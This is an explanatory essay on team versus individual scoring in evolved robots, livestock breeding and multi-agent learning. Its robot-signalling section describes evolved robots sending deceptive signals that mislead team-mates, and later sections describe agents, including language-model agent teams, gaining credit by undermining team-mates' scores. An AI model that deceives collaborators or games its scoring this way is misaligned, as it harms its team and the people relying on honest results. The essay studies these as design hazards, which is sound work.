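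The 2009 experiments also left out teams with intermediate relatedness, such as those with several clones of each type. The later food-sharing experiment showed that partly related robots can evolve to share, but sharing needed no coordination. The two experiments leave unclear how well partly related teams would learn to push large tokens together.

### Robots that signalled to each other

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had already used the same two-by-two design in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007) to test whether robots would evolve to share information. Their simulated robots foraged in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by the shade of the floor when it got close. For each twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at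 the food and lost a point if it was at the poison.

Each robot could also turn on a blue light that other robots could see. Turning it on did not directly reduce the robot's fitness, but drawing others to the food could, because only eight of the ten robots in a team could feed at once. The genome determined when a robot lit up and how it responded to blue light. Floreano and colleagues did not assign a meaning to either behaviour in advance, and robots in the first generation had random genomes.

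The experiment again used 100 teams of ten robots and 20 runs of each combination, but each run lasted 500 generations and the selection method was different. The robots with an equal chance of becoming parents were the 200 best individuals under individual selection, and all 200 members of the 20 best teams under team selection. For comparison, Floreano and colleagues also evolved robots whose blue lights did not work.

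Without lights, identical teams did best under team selection. Mixed teams did worst under team selection, as they had with small tokens. Under individual selection, both kinds of team fell in between. In the token experiments, by contrast, identical teams did equally well under either kind of selection.

The selection method may explain the difference. Under proportionate selection, a team's chance of reproducing is the sum of its members' chances, so picking individual clones is equivalent to picking their team. With a cut-off, a genome with a mediocre average score can succeed because a few of its copies were lucky. Waibel and colleagues tested this possibility in extra experiments where only the best 30% reproduced, but found no difference in their tasks. Luck may have mattered more around a food source that could not fit everyone. Scoring identical agents by their team's total is safer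 than assuming that the choice doesn't matter.

With working lights, three of the four combinations evolved useful signals and collected more food than the same combination without lights. In identical teams under team selection, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they also avoided blue light. Teams that signalled food had an average score of about 260, compared with 197 for teams that signalled poison.

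Even so, none of the teams that signalled poison switched signals during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal would have sent its companions the wrong way, and one that changed only its response would have gone the wrong way itself. Aligned interests let the robots develop a common signal, but the robots could still get stuck with the worse one.

The other two successful combinations were identical teams under individual selection and mixed teams under team selection. In these teams, robots that signalled poison lit up only 18% and 24% of the time when they detected it, respectively, compared with 82% in identical teams under team selection. With the convention less firmly established, robots in four runs switched to signalling food.

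Mixed teams under individual selection evolved misleading signals instead. Robots tended to light up far from the food, but in 17 of 20 runs other robots were attracted to blue light. These teams collected significantly less food than teams whose lights did not work.

Robots kept following signals that led them away from food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this response evolved before the signals became misleading. Robots in early generations lit up at random, and because they gathered around the food, there was more blue light there. Approaching blue light was therefore a good way to find food. Once most robots did this, a robot that lit up away from the food could draw competitors away from it.

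Two findings support this explanation. When Floreano and colleagues forced robots to light up at random, the robots evolved to approach blue light. In the main experiment, the robots' attraction to blue light weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as expected if the signal had become unreliable. Floreano and colleagues call the signals deceptive. Sending competitors away from food gave a robot more offspring, and the fitness criterion did not count the loss to its team-mates.

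The trade-off is clearest in mixed teams under team selection. Without lights to signal with, they were the worst foragers, because team selection was poor at identifying good robots. But when they could signal, they evolved signals that helped one another, while mixed teams under the more efficient individual selection misled one another.

### Groups that grow and split

In all these experiments, the program builds new teams from scratch every generation. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population in which groups compete even though nobody scores the groups. Agents reproduce one at a time, with a probability proportional to their scores, and an offspring joins its parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size *n*, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and a random group disappears so that the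 number of groups stays at *m*.

Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within a group, but groups with many cooperators grow faster and so split more often. If helping costs *c* and provides a benefit *b* to the rest of the group, selection favours cooperation when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

Selection "favours" cooperation here if the descendants of a single cooperator in a population of defectors are more likely to take over than those of a mutant whose behaviour makes no difference. Even when selection favours cooperation in this sense, most such cooperators' lineages will die out.

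The condition is equivalent to *m*(*b* − *c*) > *nc*, so cooperation benefits from many small groups. In the running game, *b*/*c* is 3. Selection favours cooperation if 1,000 agents live in 100 groups of up to ten, where the threshold is 1.1, but not if they live in ten groups of up to 100, where the threshold is 11.

Migration between groups makes cooperation harder because it can introduce defectors into groups of cooperators. If an offspring migrates with probability λ and a full group splits with probability *q*, the threshold rises by λ/*q*, so even rare migration can matter if splitting is rarer. With 100 groups of ten, a migration probability of 0.002 and a splitting probability of 0.001 would raise the threshold from 1.1 to 3.1, just enough to make cooperation fail in the running game.

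The formula assumes many groups, many agents per group, and splitting and migration so rare that one type takes over a group before either happens. It also assumes weak selection, and this assumption is easy to violate. In the running game, a lone cooperator among nine defectors gives up its only point and scores 0. Under proportionate selection it cannot reproduce, let alone take over the group, even though 3 is well above the threshold of 1.1. Adding 100 points to every agent's score would leave costs and benefits unchanged but weaken selection enough for cooperators to take over some groups by chance.

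Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a different process from kin selection, Hamilton's explanation based on relatedness. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) disagreed and derived the same condition using relatedness. Because groups split so rarely, all the members of a group descend from a single ancestor by the time it splits. Their relatedness is then 1, so the competing groups are in effect teams of identical individuals.

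Lehmann and colleagues also considered a population that replaces all its members every generation, as many evolutionary algorithms do. The condition is the same, except that the average number of migrants in a group takes the place of λ/*q*. They conclude that the two theories describe the same process. Both lead to the same threshold, so a designer can use it without choosing between the theories.

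Who competes with whom matters more. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection assume that every group competes equally with all the others. Local competition can reduce the net benefit of helping, as it did when offspring could replace only their parents' neighbours. A program that ranks all teams in one pool avoids this problem, but a program where new teams replace only neighbouring teams may not.

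### When team scores speed up the search

Team selection was inefficient in the foraging task with small tokens because each robot could demonstrate its ability alone. In other tasks, an agent scores zero until it has every part of a complicated solution. Individual scores are useless at the start of evolution in these tasks, because almost no agent has the whole solution yet.

Houghton (2024) built a simple model of such a task in *Cooperation as well as learning*. Each of 1,024 agents has 20 genes, which can be 0 or 1, and a trait that needs all 20 to be 1. Each gene has a 30% chance of starting as 1, so an agent has about a 1 in 29 billion chance of starting with the full set, and having 19 is no better than having none. The model is based on a 1987 simulation by Hinton and Nowlan, who showed that learning during an agent's lifetime can help evolution find such a set.

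Houghton replaced learning with cooperation. The program puts agents in random groups of four, and a group succeeds if, at each of the 20 positions, at least one member has a 1. At the start, about 1 group in 240 succeeds, or roughly one of the 256 groups. Unsuccessful agents try again in new groups, for up to 20 rounds per generation. An agent whose group succeeds in the first round is 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that never succeeds, however many of the 1s it contributed.

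An agent with more 1s is more likely to complete a group, so selection can now reward part of the solution. The average number of 1s rose rapidly from 6 to 16 and then slowly to nearly 20. In the comparison runs without cooperation, evolution did not find the full set.

An agent loses nothing by supplying a 1 in this model, so its interests don't conflict with its group's. Houghton offers the model as a demonstration, not a proof, and the model doesn't show whether team scores would help as much if agents lost something by supplying 1s.

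The average rises slowly after 16, which again shows the weakness of team scores. When agents have 16 of the 20 genes on average, 97% of groups succeed, and an agent's missing genes rarely matter because its companions have them. Houghton therefore tried another rule for choosing parents. The program still picked a group according to its success, but if any member had all 20 genes, that agent became the parent. The average then rose rapidly to 20.

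## What selecting whole groups did to hens and beetles

Animal breeders face the same choice between individual and team scores, and for most of the history of livestock breeding they have picked the best individuals. This causes trouble when laying hens share a cage, because they peck one another, sometimes to death. Egg producers trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage.

### Breeding hens by the cage

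In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began breeding hens by the performance of whole cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected the entire family. He also maintained an unselected control line of about the same size in one-bird cages.

| Selected line, in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
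|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Muir called this speed the most surprising finding. The laying rate kept rising by about 4 percentage points per generation.

Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. A hen that lives 348 days and lays at the old rate of 0.52 eggs a day produces about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 additional eggs. The rest came from hens laying more often.

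In generation 6 the control line, whose hens were caged alone, lost 9.1% of them, so the selected hens survived about as well in groups as unselected hens did alone. But the control hens don't show how unselected hens would have done in group cages that year, so part of the fall in mortality from 68% could reflect a bad early year or better husbandry.

Side-by-side comparisons make that unlikely to be the main explanation. In a companion paper with the same title, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the selected line, the control line and a commercial strain, all with intact beaks, in both one-hen and 12-hen cages. *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) reports that at 58 weeks the selected line had significantly lower mortality than both a control group and a commercial line. The Western Producer, a farming newspaper, reports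 that 20% of the selected hens died in communal cages, against 89% of the commercial ones. The commercial birds had different ancestors, so the level of selection may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the best layers can be the worst cage-mates

A hen can lay more eggs than her cage-mates by converting food into eggs more efficiently or by driving the others away from the food, and her egg count doesn't show which she did. If refraining from pecking has the same payoffs as helping in the running game, a breeder who picks the best layers from randomly mixed cages picks peckers, and the next generation lays less. A hen tested alone can't gain from pecking, but the breeder also can't see how she treats others.

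This seems to have happened in practice. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) summarises earlier work on hens that started individual and group selection from the same base population. Group selection greatly improved survival, while individual selection made it worse. The individually selected hens pecked feathers extensively, killed more of their cage-mates and laid fewer eggs in a year, although the breeders had selected them for production.

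Muir combined two of the remedies from the robot experiments by comparing whole groups and filling each group with relatives. Half-sisters have a relatedness of about a quarter, below the running game's threshold of one third, so peckers would still win if the breeder compared individuals. If the breeder compares cages instead, restrained hens win. In cages of ten half-sisters, a restrained hen's cage scores on average 0.65 points per bird more than a pecker's cage, compared with 0.2 in cages of strangers.

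### Effects on oneself and effects on others

Conventional breeding theory assumes that an animal's genes affect only its own performance. The geneticist Bruce Griffing dropped this assumption in the 1960s and added what he called associative effects. Biologists now call them indirect genetic effects: heritable effects of one individual's genes on the traits of others. In a group of *n* animals, the performance of animal *i* is

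*Pᵢ* = *Dᵢ* + (sum of *Iⱼ* over its companions *j*) + *Eᵢ*,

where *D* is the direct effect of an animal's genes on itself, *I* is the effect of its genes on each companion, and *E* covers everything that is not inherited. An animal's total breeding value, meaning what its genes contribute to the performance of the whole population, is

*Tᵢ* = *Dᵢ* + (*n* − 1)*Iᵢ*.

In the running game with groups of ten, a cooperator's *D* is 1 lower than a defector's and its *I* is ⅓ higher, so its total breeding value is higher by −1 + 9 × ⅓ = 2. Selecting individuals by *Pᵢ* is a problem because this score contains the animal's own *D* and its companions' *I*, but not its own *I*, which appears in its competitors' scores.

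Muir and colleagues measured these effects in Japanese quail, which are prone to aggression and cannibalism. They kept 16 quail to a cage, fed them once a day from a short trough, and selected for weight at 43 days. A bird that died before it was weighed counted as zero. In one treatment all the cage-mates had the same father, and in the other no two did.

The variance of *D* was 24.6, the variance of *I* was 1.04, and their covariance was −1.2. The indirect variance looks negligible, but each quail affects 15 others. The variance of total breeding values is

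24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6.

On the same estimates, the variance of the weights is only about 165 when cage-mates are unrelated, so the quail differed more in their inherited effect on the whole cage than in their own weights. This is impossible under conventional theory, where heritable variation is only a part of visible variation. Such large heritable variation may explain why Muir's hens improved so fast. Muir and colleagues suggest it as the reason the hens' early response to group selection was larger than the parents' own superiority.

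The negative covariance means that genes that made a quail heavier tended to make its cage-mates lighter. If a breeder picks the heaviest quail from cages of strangers, the expected gain is proportional to the covariance between *P* and *T*, which is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6. Harm to cage-mates cancels almost three quarters of the direct gain. Relatedness among cage-mates adds *r* × (15² × 1.04 − 15 × 1.2), which is 54 for half-siblings and brings the total to about 61, roughly nine times the figure for strangers.

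This calculation is approximate because Muir and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical method to rank the birds, but the trial results were close to it. Over 17 overlapping rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the cages of relatives and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the cages of relatives and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

But the trial can't fully separate relatedness from group selection. The ranking method used information from a bird's relatives, so when the relatives shared its cage, the method also gave weight to the cage's performance. Piter Bijma and others describe this weighting with an index that adds *g* times the companions' scores to the animal's own. Setting *g* to 0 gives individual selection, and setting it to 1 gives group selection. In randomly mixed groups playing the running game, a cooperator's index exceeds a defector's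 by 3*g* − 1, so the cooperator scores higher only when *g* is above one third, the same threshold as for relatedness.

Muir and colleagues calculated that full group selection would give the greatest response in their quail, but that putting 20% of the weight on the group would come close. They prefer the 20% weighting because keeping or rejecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from, which increases inbreeding and uses up the genetic variety needed for later improvement.

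### Beetles selected for high and low numbers

Two decades before the hen results, Michael Wade selected whole populations of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. In the experiment reported in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976), he counted the adults in each population every 37 days. In one treatment he used the populations with the most adults to found the next set, and in another he used those with the fewest. In a control series he did not select among populations, but individuals within each one still competed.

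The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* gives the averages for the selected lines after nine rounds:

| Selection among populations | Adults after nine rounds |
|---|---|
| For high numbers | 178 |
| None | about 50 |
| For low numbers | 20 |

Selection for high numbers thus mostly prevented a collapse. Competition within the populations was reducing numbers, probably in part through cannibalism, since a beetle that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a future competitor. Selection for high numbers had to counteract this decline, while selection for low numbers added to it.

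The populations in the low line shrank in different ways. Some had higher rates of cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that the responses varied because a population can stay small in many ways. The selection criterion was the number of adults, and eating an egg reduces that number as much as not laying it.

In Muir's cages, by contrast, killing a companion lowered the score, because a dead hen lays no eggs. Muir never scored the hens' temperament. "We select based on productivity … except we've changed the unit of selection," he told The Western Producer. Gentler hens evolved because aggression reduced egg production so much that curbing it was an easy way to raise a cage's output. If the hens had been able to injure one another without affecting egg production, selecting whole cages would have done little to stop them.

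Wade's experiment demonstrates this point better than a comparison between hens and beetles, because only the criterion changed. Wade used the same species and selected whole populations in both lines. One criterion worked against cannibalism, but populations could meet the other through it. A designer who scores teams still has to ask which behaviours would raise the team's score, and which of those would also benefit the individual. Behaviour that does both is likely to evolve first, whether or not the designer intended it.

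### Yudkowsky's account

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made both experiments familiar to readers outside biology. His essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) is about biologists who believed, before the mid-1960s, that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. He argues that they chose this hypothesis because they found it appealing, then looked for a mechanism to support it.

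He also objects on mathematical grounds that restraint is unlikely to satisfy Hamilton's rule. He cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruists lose 3% of their fitness and purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as selfish ones. Altruists and selfish individuals coexist under these conditions, but doubling either the group size or the fitness loss eliminates the altruists. Conditions this favourable seem unlikely among wild foxes, but a breeder can impose them.

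Yudkowsky then writes that when Wade selected for low numbers, the beetles did not restrain their breeding, and the adults instead evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". This is partly right, since cannibalism did increase in some populations, and it is a good example of a solution that someone hoping for restraint would overlook.

But his account leaves out the populations that laid fewer eggs or developed more slowly. Reduced egg-laying is fairly close to the outcome he says did not occur, although it may not have been restraint, since inbreeding could also have made the beetles less fertile. The detail about female larvae does not seem to come from Wade's paper. Larvae, not adults, are also the main egg-eaters in this species. Flinn and Campbell found that over four days, larvae ate 12 eggs, adult females seven and adult males two.

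The essay also omits the beetle line that Wade selected for high numbers, in which group selection kept the population up despite competition within it. That result doesn't support the old theory about predators, because Wade imposed the selection himself. But it matters to anyone who takes the beetles as evidence that selecting groups favors bad behavior among their members.

In another essay from the same month, Yudkowsky used Muir's hens to warn that breeding from the best layer may produce the most dominant hen instead of the most efficient one. The 2013 summary of the hen experiments supports this warning.

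### Later experiments

In *Multilevel selection*, Goodnight (2005) lists a dozen entries for laboratory experiments on group selection, in organisms from microbes to chickens. All found a significant response, usually larger than classical models suggest. One reason he gives is that those models assumed the members of selected groups mixed before forming new groups. Wade instead kept each population's descendants together, so differences between populations could build up over several generations.

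Goodnight's other reason is that selection on groups can act on interactions, which individual selection may miss. In one of his own experiments, he selected communities of two flour beetle species for population size or for how many beetles emigrated. The communities responded, but the differences disappeared when he raised each species alone. When he paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration returned. The differences in population size did not, because selection had produced two species whose behaviour depended on each other's genes.

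The literature has grown quickly since then. Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) describes a review, led by César Marín and co-authored by Wade, that screened nearly 3,000 articles and found 280 studies with direct evidence of selection at more than one level, 199 of them published between 2012 and 2024. The total is weak evidence of how often group selection works, because the review kept only studies that documented it. The reviewers also acknowledge that researchers probably left some negative results unpublished.

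*Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* reports changes in cereals selected by group in a recent trial. The researchers caution that they can't attribute these changes to group selection, because they compared the plants with conventional varieties nearby and with the first generation grown in the field. They recommend starting control groups from the same seed and choosing at random which ones to propagate, which would be equivalent to a neutral control in artificial evolution.

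Commercial poultry breeders now routinely use group information. According to WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, they place groups of hens with the same father on different farms and in different types of housing, because only some families perform similarly everywhere. Survival responds most to this kind of selection, followed by egg production and then temperament.

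## Dividing a team's score among its members

The larger a mixed team is, the harder it is to judge any one member by the team's score. In the running example, a cooperator adds 2 points to its team's total, whatever the team's size. When half the population cooperates, chance differences among the other members typically shift that total by about 3 points either way in a team of ten, and by about 10 in a team of 100. Selection can still favour cooperators on average, but it needs many trials or generations.

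Individual scores avoid this noise but reward free-riding, as can extra rewards for individuals. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary extra rewards may encourage free-riding or stabilise undesirable conventions. Ideally, an agent's score would depend mostly on its own behaviour but rise only when the team does better.

### The difference score

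Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, use a score with both properties, based on earlier theory by Wolpert and Tumer. Each agent gets the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z₋ᵢ* + *cᵢ*).

Here *G* is the team's result, *z* is the state of the world including everyone's actions, *z₋ᵢ* is the part of *z* that agent *i* does not affect, and *cᵢ* is a fixed default that replaces the agent. The default can be no agent, or an agent that stands still or defects.

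If agent *i* changes its action while everyone else's behaviour stays the same, its score changes by exactly as much as the team's result, because the second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* does. A shared team score has this property too, but the second term also cancels much of what the other agents contributed.

In the running game, if the team's result is its members' total score and the default is a defector, a cooperator's difference score is 2, because helping lowers its own score by 1 and raises the others' total by 3. A defector's difference score is 0. Chance differences in team-mates no longer affect either score. If the designer adds 1 to every score so that defectors still leave some offspring, proportionate selection raises cooperators from 50% to 75% in one generation, compared with 52.5% when mixed teams share a score.

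A cooperator's total breeding value was also 2 points higher than a defector's. Poultry breeders have to estimate total breeding value statistically from many birds, but a designer with a simulator can often calculate what the team's result would be without the agent. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible, because the designer may not know the formula behind the team's result or may lack information about the whole team. They use an estimate from local information instead.

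The choice of default also matters. In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) evolved agents that had to spread out across a plane. Removing any agent gave the others more room, so comparing the team with and without an agent made every agent seem harmful. Colby and Tumer instead replaced the removed agent with a default one at a fixed distance from its nearest neighbour.

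Agogino and Tumer tested difference scores on simulated planetary rovers. In the simplest version, ten rovers had 15 time steps to observe points of interest. Closer observations were worth more, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counted towards the team's result. A rover's difference score was the value it added beyond what the next-closest rover would have obtained. For comparison, other rovers evolved under the shared team result or under a selfish score that ignored whether another rover was closer.

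Rovers with the selfish score improved faster at first than those with the shared score, but then levelled off and fell behind. Difference scores beat both by a wide margin. They also did best with 30 rovers and new random positions for the points in every trial. The selfish score did particularly badly in that setting, probably because rovers headed for valuable points that others were already observing. Agogino and Tumer reported an advantage over the shared score of up to 600%, although Colby and Tumer later found much smaller gains.

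### A token that needs two pushers

Difference scores can be misleading when agents duplicate one another's work. Suppose three robots share an arena with one token, which is worth 10 points to the team and needs at least two pushers. With an idle robot as the default, the scores are:

| Robots pushing | Team's result | Each pusher's score | Each idler's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
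| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | no idlers |

When two robots push the token, it stays put if either one stops, so each gets credit for all 10 points. When three push, any one of them could stop without changing the result, so each scores 0, the same as three robots that never moved, even though the team succeeded. The zeros correctly measure the effect of one robot stopping, but if two stopped, the team would lose the 10 points.

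A lone pusher also scores 0, so selection can't reward the first step towards pushing together. This can halt evolution. Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020), in *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, studied rovers that had to perform a task simultaneously. The only teams that learned used "fitness critics", which estimate the value of individual actions from the results of whole trials.

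The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles redundant pushers better. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists its main properties, which are that agents who contribute equally get equal credit, agents who contribute nothing get none, and the credits add up to the team's result. Two pushers and an idler get 5, 5 and 0, which matches the 5-point rule in Waibel and colleagues' experiments. If all three push, each gets 3.33.

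But a robot then gains 3.33 points by joining two others that don't need its help. So although the Shapley value solves the redundancy problem, it can reward a robot for lowering the team's result. If each pusher used 1 point's worth of the team's energy, joining would raise the robot's Shapley value by 2.33 and lower the team's result by 1.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the result of every possible subset of the team. There are 8 subsets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. *AEL* (2026), which evolves an agent's planner, tools and memory, compares Shapley values with several other ways of assigning credit to these three components. Its main configuration gives each component a third of the credit.

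### When team-mates compete for offspring

The argument that difference scores are aligned rests on comparing an agent's score with what the same agent would have scored by acting differently. But selection compares an agent's score with those of other agents, so an agent can gain offspring by lowering its rivals' scores, even if its own score falls too.

Suppose again that each pusher uses energy worth 1 point. With two robots pushing, the team's result is 8, the pushers score 9 each and the idler scores 0. If the idler joins in, the result falls to 7 and all three score −1. Suppose also that 2 is added to every score to keep them positive, and that the three robots compete only with one another under proportionate selection. Joining then lowers the third robot's own score from 2 to 1, but it quadruples the robot's expected number of offspring, from 0.25 to 1, because each rival's score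 drops from 11 to 1. The third robot thus increases its fitness by joining, even though this makes the team worse off.

This trick fails in a large population. If the robots compete in a pool of 300 with the same average score, the third robot lowers that average by only 0.07 when it joins, and its expected offspring fall from 0.25 to about 0.13.

With enough random mixing, difference scores move the population towards a better average team result. If a share *p* of the robots always push and the rest never do, a pusher scores 9 when exactly one of its two companions pushes and −1 otherwise, which averages 20*p*(1 − *p*) − 1. Idlers score 0. If more than about 5% of robots push at the start, the population settles at about 95% pushers, which is also where random teams do best on average. The difference score mainly removes noise, since a shared team score would produce the same average gap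 between pushers and idlers and so lead to the same point.

Even in a large population, pushing dies out if fewer than 5% of robots start with it, and random teams don't always contain the right mix of pushers and idlers. When 95% of robots are pushers, teams score 7.1 on average, whereas a team of two pushers and an idler would score 8.

Small pools of competitors occur in practice. *TacoMAS* (2026) adjusts teams of language model agents while they work on a task. A judge scores each agent's contribution, and the system compares that score with the team's average to decide how much influence the agent gets next. Team-mates therefore compete directly, and an agent could benefit from making another's work redundant.

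### One population for each role

A designer can avoid competition between team-mates by breeding each role in a separate population. Potter and De Jong introduced this method, called cooperative coevolution, in the 1990s. Their first algorithm split a problem into parts, gave each part its own population, and tested each candidate by combining it with the best solutions so far for the other parts (*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning via Cooperative Coevolution*, 2024).

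Colby and Tumer's standard version picks the partners at random. For a team of ten, the program maintains ten populations of neural networks and repeats four steps:

1. Each population doubles in size by adding a mutated copy of every network.
2. The program forms teams by drawing one network at random from each population.
3. Each team attempts the task, and every member receives either the team's result or its own difference score.
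4. Each population shrinks back to its original size, with better-scoring networks more likely to survive.

An agent now competes only with other candidates for its own role, so it can't gain offspring by making a team-mate look worse, and a free-rider can no longer outbreed the team-mates it exploits, even with a shared score. The populations can also specialise. In the token example, two can evolve pushers while the third evolves idlers, which gives a result of 8 every time.

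Agogino and Tumer also gave each rover its own population. Their results are good evidence for difference scores in that setting, but they don't show how well such scores work when team-mates compete for offspring.

### Settling for a safe solution

Cooperative coevolution has a weakness of its own: it tends to favour agents that do reasonably well with many partners over agents that would form the best team. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Suppose two robots from separate populations can either push a large token worth 10, which needs both of them, or collect small tokens worth 4 each. The team's results are:

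| | Partner pushes | Partner collects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes | 10 | 4 |
| Robot collects | 4 | 8 |

If one robot in five pushes at the start, a pusher's team averages 5.2 points and a collector's averages 7.2. Selection then makes pushing rarer in both populations until every team scores 8. If only one robot in a team then switches to pushing, the team's score falls to 4, so both populations keep collecting.

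Difference scores slow this process but don't reverse it. Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, proved that when the best action currently scores below average, its share in the next generation is higher under difference scores than under the team's result. In the example, pushers fall from 20% to 17.0% under difference scores, compared with 15.3% under the team's result.

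Colby and Tumer's formula subtracts the average result of a robot's possible actions and adds the highest possible payoff to keep scores positive. In the example, this adds 3.8 to every robot's expected score, which weakens selection just as a bonus for finishing the trial would. Pushers then disappear more slowly, but they would also spread more slowly once pushing became worthwhile. Colby and Tumer also prove that difference scores leave the ranking of actions and the game's equilibria unchanged. Their model uses average scores, so it leaves out the noise that difference scores are good at removing.

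Liviu Panait, Sean Luke and their co-workers proposed two remedies that change how the program estimates an agent's potential. In one, called leniency, the program tests each agent with several sets of partners and keeps only its best result. If every robot in the example gets ten partners, a pusher has an 89% chance of being paired with at least one other pusher. Its best result then averages 9.4, compared with 8.0 for a collector, so pushing spreads.

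The other remedy bases part of an agent's score on an estimate of how it would do with ideal partners. In the example, pushing spreads if this estimate has more than half the weight. The estimate is hard to make when nobody knows what the ideal team looks like.

Colby and Tumer's 2012 paper offers a practical substitute, a "hall of fame" that stores the best teams so far. Half of an agent's score is its difference score in its own team. The other half is the change in the best stored team's result when the agent takes over the corresponding role. The hall of fame helps only after some team has found the better solution by chance. If the best stored team consists of two collectors, replacing one with a pusher lowers the team's result.

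Colby and Tumer compared these methods in teams of 10 to 100 agents, running each algorithm 100 times on the spreading task and 50 times on a rover task. Difference scores improved team performance by up to 50% over the shared score, and adding the hall of fame raised the gain to as much as 75%. In the spreading task, leniency made almost no difference to teams of ten but helped larger teams. But the lenient version began with ten times as many trials per generation, so part of its advantage may come from the extra testing.

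Designers sometimes want agents that do well with many partners, for instance if teams will change after evolution ends. For this case, Cook and Tumer's *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams* combines an agent's counterfactual scores from several different teams.

### Keeping individual and team objectives separate

A designer can also treat individual and team scores as separate objectives instead of adding them together. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (Rollins and Schrum, 2017) uses a method that ranks one agent above another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When neither agent ranks above the other, the method favours the one whose combination of scores is less common.

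They evolved three predators to catch two prey on a 100 by 100 grid. The edges of the grid wrapped around, so the predators couldn't corner the prey and had to surround them. Each predator came from its own population, and the program tested every candidate in ten randomly chosen teams. Rollins and Schrum compared three sets of objectives:

| Condition | Prey caught | Distance from each prey at the end |
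|---|---|---|
| Individual | by this predator | this predator's distance |
| Team | by the whole team | average distance of all three predators |
| Both | both counts | both measures |

In 30 runs per condition, each lasting 300 generations, predators with ordinary neural networks did significantly worse under team objectives alone than under individual objectives alone or both combined. The last two conditions worked about equally well.

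In the token experiments, individual selection led robots to neglect the cooperative task. The predators, however, didn't compete with their team-mates for offspring, and a predator that blocked the prey's escape could end up catching it, so helping the team often raised a predator's individual score.

The team's distance objective also penalised good teamwork. A predator that waited far away to block the prey worsened the average distance for everyone. Rollins and Schrum suspect that this caused the poor results and suggest testing other team objectives. Their experiment is better evidence against this measure than against team scores in general.

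The difference disappeared when the networks had a second set of outputs and evolution determined when to use each set. Predators then switched between chasing prey and supporting their team-mates. Under all three conditions, these teams caught nearly all the prey, and most of the improvement came in the first 150 generations.

### Recent work on credit in evolved teams

A team's score can be that of its weakest or strongest member instead of a total or an average. In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) gave every member of a group the score of the member that had collected the least food. Groups of four agents foraged on a 16 by 16 grid for 100 time steps and could hand food to one another. For comparison, members of other groups received a score based on the group's average or on its best forager.

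Over 40 runs of 50,000 generations each, groups of clones collected the most food when a group's score was either the average or the minimum of its members' scores. Total food did not differ significantly between the two rules, but using the minimum led to a more even distribution among members. A designer who cares about equality could therefore use the minimum in this task without a measurable loss of food.

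Schossau and colleagues also say that their agents do better than purely selfish ones. The experiment can't establish this, because all three rules gave every member of a group the same score, so no agents were rewarded only for their own food. The weakest-member rule can also make credit assignment harder in mixed groups. If four agents collect 2, 5, 6 and 7 pieces of food, the group scores 2, and it still scores 2 if one of the better foragers collects more and keeps the extra food.

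Other systems assign credit by tracing which parts were active when the team succeeded, but this can reward free-riders. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an early example in classifier systems, which are programs made of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output passed part of its reward back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules could then accumulate reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves.

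A similar problem affects teams of language model agents that improve by revising reusable skills instead of changing the model's weights. If the system credits every skill in use during a successful run, it also credits any skill that made success less likely. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the team answer each question several times with the same set of skills, then compare the runs to work out which agent's use of which skill affected the result. Their method also diagnoses failed runs, which matters because comparing runs reveals little about a skill that every run uses in the same way.

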